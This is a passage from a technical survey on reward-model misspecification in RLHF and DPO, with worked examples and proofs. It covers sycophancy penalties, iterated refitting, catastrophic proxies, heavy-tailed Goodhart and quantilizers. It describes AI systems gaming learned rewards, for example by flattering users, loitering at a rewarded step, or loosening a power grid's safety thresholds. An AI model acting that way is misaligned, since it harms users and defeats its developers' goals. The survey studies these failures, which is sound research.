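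$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(B,r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\big)\,d\,\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

A policy's win rate against the base policy is its average Borda score. By the small-$\beta$ formula, this is about $\tfrac12+\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(B,r)$. If the reward model gives different scores to any of the responses, the covariance is positive and weak enough optimization raises the win rate. Otherwise, the policy doesn't change. With many prompts, the same argument applies to the within-prompt covariance averaged over prompts.

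A related version doesn't need the best fit, or even unlimited training data. The log loss of $c\,r$ is a convex function of $c$, and at $c=0$, where the model predicts an even split on every pair, it equals $\ln 2\approx0.693$. Convexity then gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(B,r)\ge\tfrac12(\ln 2-L),$$

where $L$ is the reward model's expected log loss on fresh pairs from the base policy. If $L$ is 0.60, the win rate initially rises by at least 4.7 percentage points per unit of $\beta$. Developers can estimate $L$ from votes they held out of training, so this is one of the few guarantees here that they could check.

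### Where the guarantee stops

The win rate is a single average, and other behaviours have their own covariances with the score. If raters like both accurate answers and flattering ones, weak optimization can raise both the win rate and the amount of flattery.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over prompts, not to each prompt. Suppose half of the prompts ask for facts, and each extra unit of length adds 0.5 to the log odds that raters choose an answer. The other half are casual, and each extra unit subtracts 0.1. A reward model with a single weight for length learns a weight of about 0.2, and the policy then writes longer answers to both kinds of prompts. Its average win rate rises because it gains more on factual prompts than it loses on casual ones.

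Stronger optimization can undo the first step's gain. Suppose the base policy writes short answers (length 0) 49.5% of the time, long answers (length 1) 49.5% of the time and rambling answers (length 2) 1% of the time. Raters prefer long answers to short ones 70% of the time, and prefer either to a rambling one 90% of the time. A reward model based only on length fits these votes best with a weight of +0.67 per unit, because nearly all informative pairs compare short with long. The optimized policy's win rate against the base policy rises from 50% to 52.5% at $\beta=1$ and 53.6% at $\beta=2$. It then falls to 42% at $\beta=5$, where a third of the answers are rambling, and to 13% at $\beta=10$.

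The win rate declines in the example only because the model can't give every response its own score. If it could, training on pairs from the base policy would make its scores rank responses in the order of their Borda scores, as the previous section showed. The covariance between $r$ and $B$ then couldn't be negative under any policy, so the win rate would never fall as $\beta$ grew.

Finally, the win rate is based on votes, which may not reflect the true reward. In the earlier college example, 80% of students preferred essay tips to information about a grant that the others badly needed. If the base policy gives these two responses equally often, optimization raises the win rate while lowering average utility from 0.55 towards 0.50. The same problem occurs when raters miss an error, because the flawed response keeps its high Borda score.

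### Length and accuracy again

The earlier reward model that saw only length gave it a weight of +0.2, although raters disliked length (−0.3) and valued accuracy (+1.0). The two had a correlation of 0.5 in its training data. Suppose that in the base policy's responses both features have variance $v$, and that their correlation is $\rho$. With the true reward as $g$, the small-$\beta$ formula gives a change of

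$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(-0.3\,\text{length}+\text{accuracy},\;0.2\,\text{length})=\beta v\times0.2\,(\rho-0.3).$$

The true reward rises by $0.04\,\beta v$ at a correlation of 0.5 and falls by the same amount at 0.1. If the features are normally distributed, reweighting changes their averages but not their variances or correlation, so the formula holds at every $\beta$.

The true reward rises even though padding an answer would lower it, because reweighting selects longer answers from those the base policy would already write. At a correlation of 0.5, these are accurate often enough to make up for their length. The gain may not last with real text. Once the policy mostly writes long, carefully checked answers, the remaining differences in length may be mostly padding. Further optimization lowers the true reward when accuracy rises by less than 0.3 for each extra unit of length among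 the policy's current answers.

The loss of true reward at a correlation of 0.1 doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the training pairs didn't come from the base policy. A reward model fitted to the base policy's own responses would give length a weight of $\rho-0.3$, and optimizing it would change the true reward by $\beta v(\rho-0.3)^2$, which is never negative.

### A rare response with the highest score

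Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that if the learned reward were exactly the probability that a response is acceptable, optimizing it at any strength would raise the share of responses above any threshold of acceptability. Gans then considers an example with three possible responses and a reward that is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature.

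| Response | Share under the base policy | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The base policy's average acceptability is 0.743. The learned reward covaries positively with acceptability, mainly because it ranks the first response above the second. A check on the base policy's output would therefore make the reward model look useful. But the third response has the highest reward, so as $\beta$ grows, the policy concentrates on it and average acceptability falls towards 0.4.

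Between those two ends, optimization helps at first. By our calculation, acceptability rises to 0.86 at $\beta\approx28$ and drops below its starting value at $\beta\approx121$. These values of $\beta$ are large only because the rewards are so close together. The policy's KL divergence from the base policy is 0.6 nats at the peak and 1.1 nats when the gain is gone, so a developer has little room between the best stopping point and a net loss.

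Gans assumes this reward instead of fitting it to votes, which limits what we can conclude from the example. If raters judged acceptability correctly, a reward model that could give each response any score would rank the third response last when fitted to pairs from the base policy. A fitted model could learn the assumed reward only if raters liked the spurious feature, the model couldn't separate that feature from quality, or the training pairs came from somewhere other than the base policy.

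### A minimal penalty on the behaviour

One reply is to correct the reward for a known bad behaviour. Shapira and colleagues look for a policy that agrees with users' false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. Of all such policies, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary optimized policy. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary training finds it if the developer subtracts a penalty from the score of every agreeing response:

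$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac1\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

The formula holds because optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$ and the penalty divides them by $e^{\beta\lambda}$, so this value of $\lambda$ exactly cancels the increase. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing responses or among correcting ones.

The right penalty depends on $\beta$. In the example with the rare high-scoring corrections, it is 0.79 at $\beta=0.5$, 0.09 at $\beta=1$ and zero at $\beta=2$. A developer who tuned the penalty at $\beta=0.5$ and then trained at $\beta=1$ would push agreement down to 33%. The lower agreement may be welcome when the belief is false, but the penalty no longer makes the smallest change to the policy. Computing a penalty for each prompt also takes a lot of computation, so the paper proposes one value for all prompts with false beliefs.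 This keeps average agreement steady but lets it rise on some prompts.

The penalty only stops optimization from increasing sycophancy, so a base policy that already flatters users will continue to do so. The penalty also needs a detector that recognizes both a false belief in the prompt and agreement with it in the response, including agreement through selective framing. A policy optimized against an imperfect detector will favour the kinds of agreement that the detector misses, so the developer has replaced one misspecified reward with another, though perhaps a better one. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. A later section covers their measurements of how often public reward models favour agreement.

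### Refitting on the new policy's responses

The other option is to collect votes on the optimized policy's responses, refit the reward model and optimize again. Unlike the penalty, which adjusts a fixed reward, refitting changes the comparison distribution and therefore the KL projection. In the length example with a correlation of 0.1, refitting on the policy's responses changes the weight on length from +0.2 to −0.2 and turns the loss into an equal gain.

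Refitting also restores the conditions of the first-step guarantee, now relative to the latest policy. But even if each policy improves on the one before it, the last may not improve on the first. If most raters prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, a policy can move from A to B to C and back to A with most raters favoring every move.

Even without such cycles, the rounds may not converge. The table gives the fitted weight on length for the earlier example of short, long and rambling answers, with $\beta=5$, unlimited votes, and a policy that restarts from the base policy each round.

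| Round | Votes on the latest responses only | Votes from all rounds, pooled equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| 2 | −1.81 | −0.37 |
| 3 | +0.85 | −0.16 |
| 4 | −2.11 | +0.07 |
| 5 | +0.85 | +0.19 |
| 6 | −2.11 | +0.21 |

After the first round the policy produces rambling answers, so the new votes mostly compare long answers with rambling ones and the fit penalizes length heavily. The policy then produces almost nothing but short answers, and the next votes favour length again. If each fit uses only the latest votes, this cycle continues indefinitely. Pooling votes across rounds dampens the swings, and the weight on length approaches 0.22. At that weight, optimizing the reward produces the responses on which that reward is the best fit. The policy then beats the base policy 53.4% of the time, close to the 53.6% maximum for any reweighting by length.

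Economists call such a resting point a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study people who act on a wrong model of the world and learn from the results. In equilibrium, each person's actions are the best ones given their beliefs, and the beliefs minimize the KL divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the person takes each action. In RLHF, the reward model corresponds to the beliefs and the policy to the actions. But RLHF also penalizes the policy for moving away from the base policy, so their theorems don't transfer automatically.

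Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of the finite kind they study has an equilibrium, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it must converge. In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist believes that demand is a straight line, but considers only lines that can't pass through both points. If it always charges the low price, the best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, which makes the high price look better. If it always charges the high price, the best-fitting lines make the low price look better. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist mixes the two prices, charging the low one in 35 cases out of 36, although always charging the low price would earn more.

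Another of their examples shows that the kind of misspecification matters more than its presence. A worker faces a tax whose rate rises with income. If the worker believes the tax is a fixed fraction of income, the best fit is the average rate. That is lower than the rate on additional income, so the worker works too much. If the worker instead believes the tax is a constant rate plus a fixed amount, the best fit gives the right rate for small changes around the worker's actual income. The worker then chooses the best level of effort, even though the model is wrong at other incomes. A refitted reward model could similarly be good enough if it is right about which small changes would improve the policy's current responses.

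Refitting has some experimental support. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A fixed 7-billion-parameter model, called a gold reward model, supplied the votes and stood in for the true reward. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the base policy. After four rounds, it stayed positive at such distances, and the gap between learned and true reward had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every method.

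Pooling the votes from all rounds and restarting from the base policy worked best, as in the table above. Training on only the latest votes still did better than a single round, so the wild swings in our example didn't appear. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from the previous round's policy and training on a sample of the votes from all rounds. That policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth.

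The reweighting formula suggests why recovery is hard. If training has made good responses a million times rarer than bad ones, the refitted reward must score good responses $13.8/\beta$ higher than bad ones just to make the two equally common. Restarting from the base policy avoids this problem, but then the policy can't build on earlier rounds.

The gold reward model's scores defined the true reward, so its votes always matched it. Human raters who miss a subtle error in the first round will probably miss it in the fourth, and by then the policy may be making it more often.

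## Proofs about unlimited optimization

As the optimization strength $\beta$ grows without limit, the policy puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring responses that the base policy could write. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so these responses may be unlike anything a rater has seen. Several researchers have proved that the top-scoring outcome can be very bad. Most of these proofs use an incorrect score that the researchers chose, whereas fitting a reward model produces a particular incorrect score, the KL projection. A proof therefore applies to reward models only to the extent that fitting could produce the kind of score it assumes.

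### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of attributes. People want more of each, but resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The optimizer's proxy increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others.

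If optimization settles on a state, every attribute the proxy omits is provably at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a simple example in which people value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, so true utility is $x+y$. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require $2^x+2^y\le20$. The best state has 3.32 of each, but the proxy measures only happiness. The table follows an optimizer that starts with 3 of each and wastes no resources.

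| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Utility rises while there are spare resources, then falls. The last quarter of a unit of happiness costs two units of beauty.

Minimizing an attribute doesn't always reduce utility. If the world starts with 2 each of happiness and beauty, utility rises from 4 to 4.25. It would fall from this starting point only if beauty's minimum were lower. If beauty could fall to −10, for example, happiness still couldn't exceed 4.32, so utility would end at −5.7.

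Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers this second case. It assumes that any change to the world, pushed far enough, becomes either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason. Formally, the feasible states above any given utility form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the attributes' minimums. Under this condition, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough.

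Neth objects that this condition is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee that the actual minimum is low enough. Neth also considers it too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a floor, and proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead suggests requiring that some attribute left out of the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Starting at 3 of each satisfies this condition, but starting at 2 of each doesn't.

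Neth also objects that the model covers too narrow a class of proxies. A proxy can include every attribute but weight some wrongly, or it can consist of other attributes that only correlate with the valuable ones. The minimization theorem extends to correlated proxies because its proof never uses the true utility, but it doesn't extend to proxies with wrong weights. This is a serious gap for reward models, since a network with thousands of features seems more likely to give an attribute the wrong weight than to leave it out.

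The theorem also assumes that the proxy increases in every attribute it includes, which fitting doesn't guarantee. As with the earlier length-only model, the sign of a fitted weight can depend on which pairs raters compare. If they compare the states in the last three rows of the table, the happier state always loses, so a reward model whose only input is happiness gives happiness a negative weight. Optimization would then drive happiness to its minimum instead.

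### A proxy with the wrong trade-offs

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study wrong weights using "tradeoff proxies", which increase in every attribute that people value but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some such proxy is highest when satisfaction is completely sacrificed for more meals. More generally, they prove that if the attributes are bounded, any point on the frontier, where improving one attribute means giving up some of another, maximizes some tradeoff proxy.

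The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the trade-off has to be. We can calculate this in Neth's example by using proxies that weight happiness more heavily than beauty.

| Weight on happiness relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness loses less than 3% of the attainable utility, even under unlimited optimization. It takes a 19-fold error to eliminate beauty. So in this example, most of the damage comes from choosing the worst proxy in the class.

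Cross and colleagues call a proxy $\eta$-catastrophic if unlimited optimization brings the expected true value to $\eta$ or below, from any starting distribution and by any method that concentrates on the proxy's highest values. They call it catastrophic, without the $\eta$, if optimization brings the true value down to that of the worst possible state. The term is relative, so a proxy that leads to the worst possible state counts as catastrophic even if that state is only slightly annoying.

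Their railway example uses a separate model, in which the world has finitely many states and the developers can guarantee only that the proxy is right about most of them. Two trains approach a junction, and an AI decides whether each goes straight or turns. The trains crash if both turn.

| Setting | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
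| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is wrong about one state in four, and optimizing it causes the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, there is always a catastrophic proxy that is wrong about only one state. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a proxy could be correct for 99.9999% of them and still give a crash the highest score.

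This result, too, depends mostly on choosing the worst-case error. Suppose instead that one of the four states, picked at random, gets a random score between 0 and 1. The trains then crash only 2.5% of the time, because the crash has to be the state picked (one chance in four) and its score has to exceed 0.9 (one in ten). Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that estimating the likelihood of such proxies would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce.

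If a reward model can give each of the four states its own score, and raters compare all of them and dislike crashes, fitting puts the crash last. But a more limited model can put it first without any adversary. Change the example so that each turn alone is an improvement, with values of 0.4 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only train 2 turns, 0.9 if only train 1 turns and 0 for the crash. Let the log odds of each vote equal the difference in value, and let the reward model add a fixed bonus for each turn, so that it can't represent the danger of two turns together. If raters never see a crash, the fit gives bonuses of 0.5 and 0.3, matches every vote exactly and scores the crash highest of all. By the small-gap formula, the crash stays on top as long as fewer than about one in six comparisons involve it. (This is our own calculation. It assumes that the three pairs with a crash are equally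 common, and so are the three without.)

Fitting a reward model doesn't limit its largest error. If its score were within $e$ of the true reward on every response, even unlimited optimization could pick a response at most $2e$ worse than the best one. But minimizing the log loss limits only the average loss over the comparisons that raters see, and the optimizer can choose any response.

### Selecting from a vast number of outcomes

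When there are many outcomes, an optimizer will find a wrong score even if the errors are random. Suppose a million states all have true values of at most 0.9, and 1% of them are given random scores between 0 and 1. About a thousand of these scores will exceed 0.9, so the top-scoring state is almost certainly one of the errors. But the optimizer then reaches an arbitrary state rather than the worst one, so the damage depends on what arbitrary states are like.

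Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a very capable AI pursuing an arbitrary goal produces terrible outcomes. They contrast two robots. One is controlled by an untrained network, so it falls over and is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and rearranges the world to suit a randomly chosen goal. They define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold set lower than the first robot's performance but higher than the second's, so only a competent AI can cause one.

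Their main theorem concerns how much information about people's preferences a reward must contain to avoid this. In a simplified version of their argument, all outcomes fall into $L$ groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designers have to fix the reward before the AI learns which one. The AI then picks the highest-scoring outcome in that group. To be safe, the reward has to give a good outcome the highest score in every group, so the information it must contain grows in proportion to $L$.

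If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designers want at least a 50% chance of a safe result, the theorem requires about 4 bits per group, or 4,000 bits for a thousand groups and four billion for a billion. A vote between two responses supplies at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues suggest the real figure is far higher, because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

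The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. A fitted reward model works in nearly the opposite way. If it learns from one response that raters dislike insults, it will apply this to millions of others. It also starts from a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, so the votes don't have to supply all the information. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with equal rewards and argue that the number of clusters would still be enormous, but they leave other kinds of generalization to future work.

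So the theorem doesn't show that a fitted reward fails in this way. The selection argument behind the theorem is more robust, because a fitted model's remaining errors are also most likely to matter where its score is highest. This argument applies best to AI agents whose reward depends on results. In one of the paper's examples, an AI that manages a power grid is rewarded for fewer outages, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. The argument applies less well to a chatbot whose reward model scores a single reply, because the chatbot has fewer ways to affect the world.

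### Rewarding the means as well as the end

An optimizer can go badly wrong even when the reward model fits the votes perfectly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers raters who judge a situation partly by what they expect to follow from it. For example, someone may choose vegetables over ice cream to be healthy, even though they dislike vegetables.

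Their example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a preparatory state with reward $-1$, and a goal state with reward $M$. When the agent tries to leave the waiting state, it reaches the preparatory state with a small probability $\varepsilon$. From there it can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the waiting state. We use $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

| State | True reward per visit | Value, counting what follows |
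|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Preparatory step | −1 | 97.1 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 |

The best policy always moves on and earns an average of 0.97 per period. The preparatory step has a high value only because the goal comes next.

Suppose raters compare two possible next states and vote according to these values. The researchers prove that with unlimited votes, ordinary log-loss fitting converges to the values, up to a constant. An agent that treats these values as rewards maximizes its learned reward by staying at the preparatory step forever, which earns 97.1 per period, compared with an average of 1.9 if it keeps moving on. The true reward for staying is −1 per period, the worst possible.

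A much smaller confusion has the same effect. If the learned reward is 98% true reward and 2% value, moving on is still slightly better in our example, but at 3% value the agent stays at the preparatory step. The paper proves that for any degree of confusion, however slight, the worst outcome follows if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

This proof depends less on an adversary than any other in this section. Fitting produces exactly the bad reward, and its KL divergence from the votes is zero, so no check of the model's predictions on such votes would reveal a problem. The mistake is to treat a score for how promising a situation is as a reward to be collected repeatedly.

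The result applies only in environments where the goal is hard to reach often and the step before it is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. It climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive handwashing that repeatedly gets its patients to abstain for a minute without ever curing them. A chatbot that receives one score for a complete reply can't collect the same reward twice, and in that case it helps if raters think ahead. The danger is greater for agents that receive a learned reward at every step.

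### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The proofs so far ignore the penalty for moving away from the base policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this penalty helps depends on how common extreme errors are. They write the learned score as the true reward plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Otherwise its tail is light, as in a normal distribution.

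Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. For example, suppose that under the base policy the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t$ above 1. One response in a trillion then has an error above 10,000. A policy that raises this share to one in a thousand increases the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. A policy that instead makes errors above a million occur once in 100,000 responses increases the score by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. The true reward barely changes in either case, because almost all responses are the same as before.

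With light tails, this trick requires a large divergence. If the error exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, any policy that raises the average error by 10 has a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy. With a heavy-tailed score, the average weight $Z$ in the reweighting formula is infinite for every $\beta$ above zero, so the penalized objective has no maximum and the result depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, which might still improve the true reward.

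They also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, if both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of every gain in score is a gain in true reward.

Independence is a strong assumption, and weakening it slightly can break the result. In their counterexample, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The score is then correct on average at every level of true reward, and the error has light tails. But nearly all responses with very high scores have a true reward between −1 and 1, because a large error is far more likely than an equally large true reward. (The paper gives the limit of the average true reward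 as 0. By our calculation it is 1, but either way it does not grow without limit.) Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains the declines in true reward that other researchers have measured, which a later section covers.

Two open reward models have been tested for heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Scores for random strings of tokens were also consistent with light tails, though less clearly. An adversarial search found unusual strings with higher scores, but the chat model was very unlikely to write them. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. A stronger search might find worse strings.

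Fitting a reward model to comparisons does not by itself rule out heavy tails. When the model favours a response by a gap of $d$ but raters choose it at most half of the time, the expected log loss on that pair is at least $d/2$. The best fit has an average loss of at most 0.693, since giving every response the same score achieves that. Such mistaken gaps can therefore exceed $t$ in at most a fraction $1.39/t$ of comparisons. This limit shrinks much more slowly than the $1/t^3$ in the example, so it does not rule out a heavy tail. A reward model that gave a fixed bonus per word would have a heavy tail if the base policy's response lengths did.

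A reward model that could set each response's score independently would be safer, because if it were fitted to pairs from the base policy, it would give an extreme score only to a response that wins almost every vote. Developers can also cap the score, which removes the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues caution that a cap can misrepresent the goal when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid the largest losses.

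### Limiting the optimizer

One way to avoid a bad top-scoring outcome is to stop optimizing before reaching it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimization is safe in their model if the optimizer must leave all unmentioned attributes unchanged. In the example with happiness and beauty, it would stop at a utility of 6.58. But designers usually leave attributes out because they can't measure them, which makes this rule hard to enforce. Neth discusses a less demanding policy called "chill optimization", which means stopping when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy, but it only works if the decline is noticed in time.

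In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a reward can contain about people's preferences, some reward and some limited optimization strength together do better than an uninformed policy. They limit optimization with a KL penalty, as RLHF does. The law only establishes that a suitable reward exists, whereas the first-step guarantee in the previous section applies to the fitted reward.

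A quantilizer limits optimization differently. It ranks options by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, rather than always choosing the best option. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the worry about maximization with an AI that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal definition in which options tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to their probability in the base distribution.

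A quantilizer has the advantage of limiting how much more likely every response can become, not just the average change. It can make any response at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was before optimization. Suppose that human signallers cause a crash once in a million decisions, and that an AI starts by imitating them and then optimizes the railway proxy, which gives the crash the highest score. A maximizer always causes the crash, while a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ causes it at most once in 10,000 decisions, however wrong the proxy is.

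The KL penalty gives no such protection. In the heavy-tail example, a divergence of 0.02 nats was enough to make a one-in-a-trillion event a billion times as likely. A quantilizer with $q=1\%$ has a divergence of 4.6 nats but can make that event at most 100 times as likely. Best-of-N has a similar limit. A response must be among the $N$ draws to be chosen, so its probability rises at most $N$-fold. Best-of-100 therefore gives the same protection against rare disasters as a quantilizer with $q=1\%$.

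This protection doesn't ensure that the quantilizer is useful. Picking at random from the responses above a cut-off is the same as conditioning on a high score, which Kwa and colleagues also analysed. They prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to the base policy's level as the cut-off rises. The same pattern appears in a simpler example, where 99.9% of responses have a correct score, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 0.1% exploit a flaw that gives them a huge score while their true reward averages zero.

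| Fraction kept ($q$) | Share of exploits among those kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The best $q$ depends on how often the base policy produces exploits, which developers may not know. If exploits are harmful and not merely worthless, the best $q$ is larger.

The guarantee also depends on the base policy. If 1% of the base policy's responses are harmful, a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ could produce only harmful responses. If an agent quantilizes each of its actions separately, the limits multiply. With $q=10\%$ at each of 20 steps, a harmful sequence of actions could become $10^{20}$ times as likely, so the limit has to apply to the whole sequence. For single responses, a developer can draw from the base policy until one scores above the cut-off, which takes about $1/q$ attempts.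 Training a policy to do this without the repeated draws is harder, and a comment on Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem.

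## Direct preference optimization, where the policy is the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the policy's own probabilities as the reward model. This takes less compute than two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it. But DPO can learn only rewards that the policy can represent, and this limit can make the policy worse even with unlimited votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

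### Reading a reward off a policy

The best policy under the KL penalty is the base policy reweighted by $e^{\beta r}$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

So any policy has an implicit reward. At $\beta=1$, a response that the policy writes four times as often as the base policy has an implicit reward of $\log 4\approx1.39$. DPO puts this reward into the usual log loss, where the constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt:

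$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{winner}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{winner}})}-\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{loser}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{loser}})}\right).$$

The loss depends only on how the winner's and loser's probabilities change relative to each other. Quadrupling the winner's probability alone lowers the loss as much as halving it and dividing the loser's by eight. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that nobody compared.

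Lamparth and colleagues prove that a policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, provided it produces only outputs that the base policy can produce. The earlier formulas for moderate optimization therefore apply to DPO, with the implicit reward as the score. But this reward exists only after training, so a developer can't inspect or correct it before optimizing the policy.

### How clean votes can reverse a preference

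If a policy could assign any probability to any response, its implicit reward could match any true reward, and DPO would reach the same policy as two-stage training. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one parameter changes the probabilities of many responses.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses this limit. It assumes that the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model with some true reward, so any misfit comes from the policy. DPO minimizes the log loss over the rewards the policy can express. As with ordinary reward models, this means it converges to the expressible reward with the smallest KL divergence from the votes, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it.

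Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Raters prefer B to A 73% of the time, A to C 73% and B to C 88%. The base policy writes each response equally often, and training can change only one number, $\theta$:

$$\pi(A)\propto e^{\theta},\qquad \pi(B)\propto e^{-\theta},\qquad \pi(C)\propto 1.$$

The implicit rewards are $\theta/\beta$ for A, $-\theta/\beta$ for B and 0 for C, so C is always halfway between the other two. If the policy learns that A beats C, it must also learn that A beats B, which is false. Votes for A over C raise $\theta$, and votes for B over A or C lower it.

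The table shows the outcome at $\beta=1$ with unlimited votes. Gopalan and colleagues report the first two DPO results, and we calculated the rest.

| Training | Share of comparisons (AB / AC / BC) | $\theta$ | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 8% / 83% / 8% | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO | 33% / 33% / 33% | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
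| DPO | 83% / 8% / 8% | −0.49 | 19% | 50% | 31% | 1.19 |
| DPO | 8% / 8% / 83% | −1.32 | 5% | 75% | 20% | 1.55 |
| Two-stage | Any of these | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, the best response becomes less common than before training, and the average reward falls. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens whenever more than about 65% of comparisons are between A and C.

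The policy in the last DPO row has a higher reward than the one from two-stage training, but only because it has moved further from the base policy than the penalty justifies (0.40 nats against 0.26). After subtracting the penalty, two-stage training scores slightly higher.

### Why two-stage training avoids the reversal

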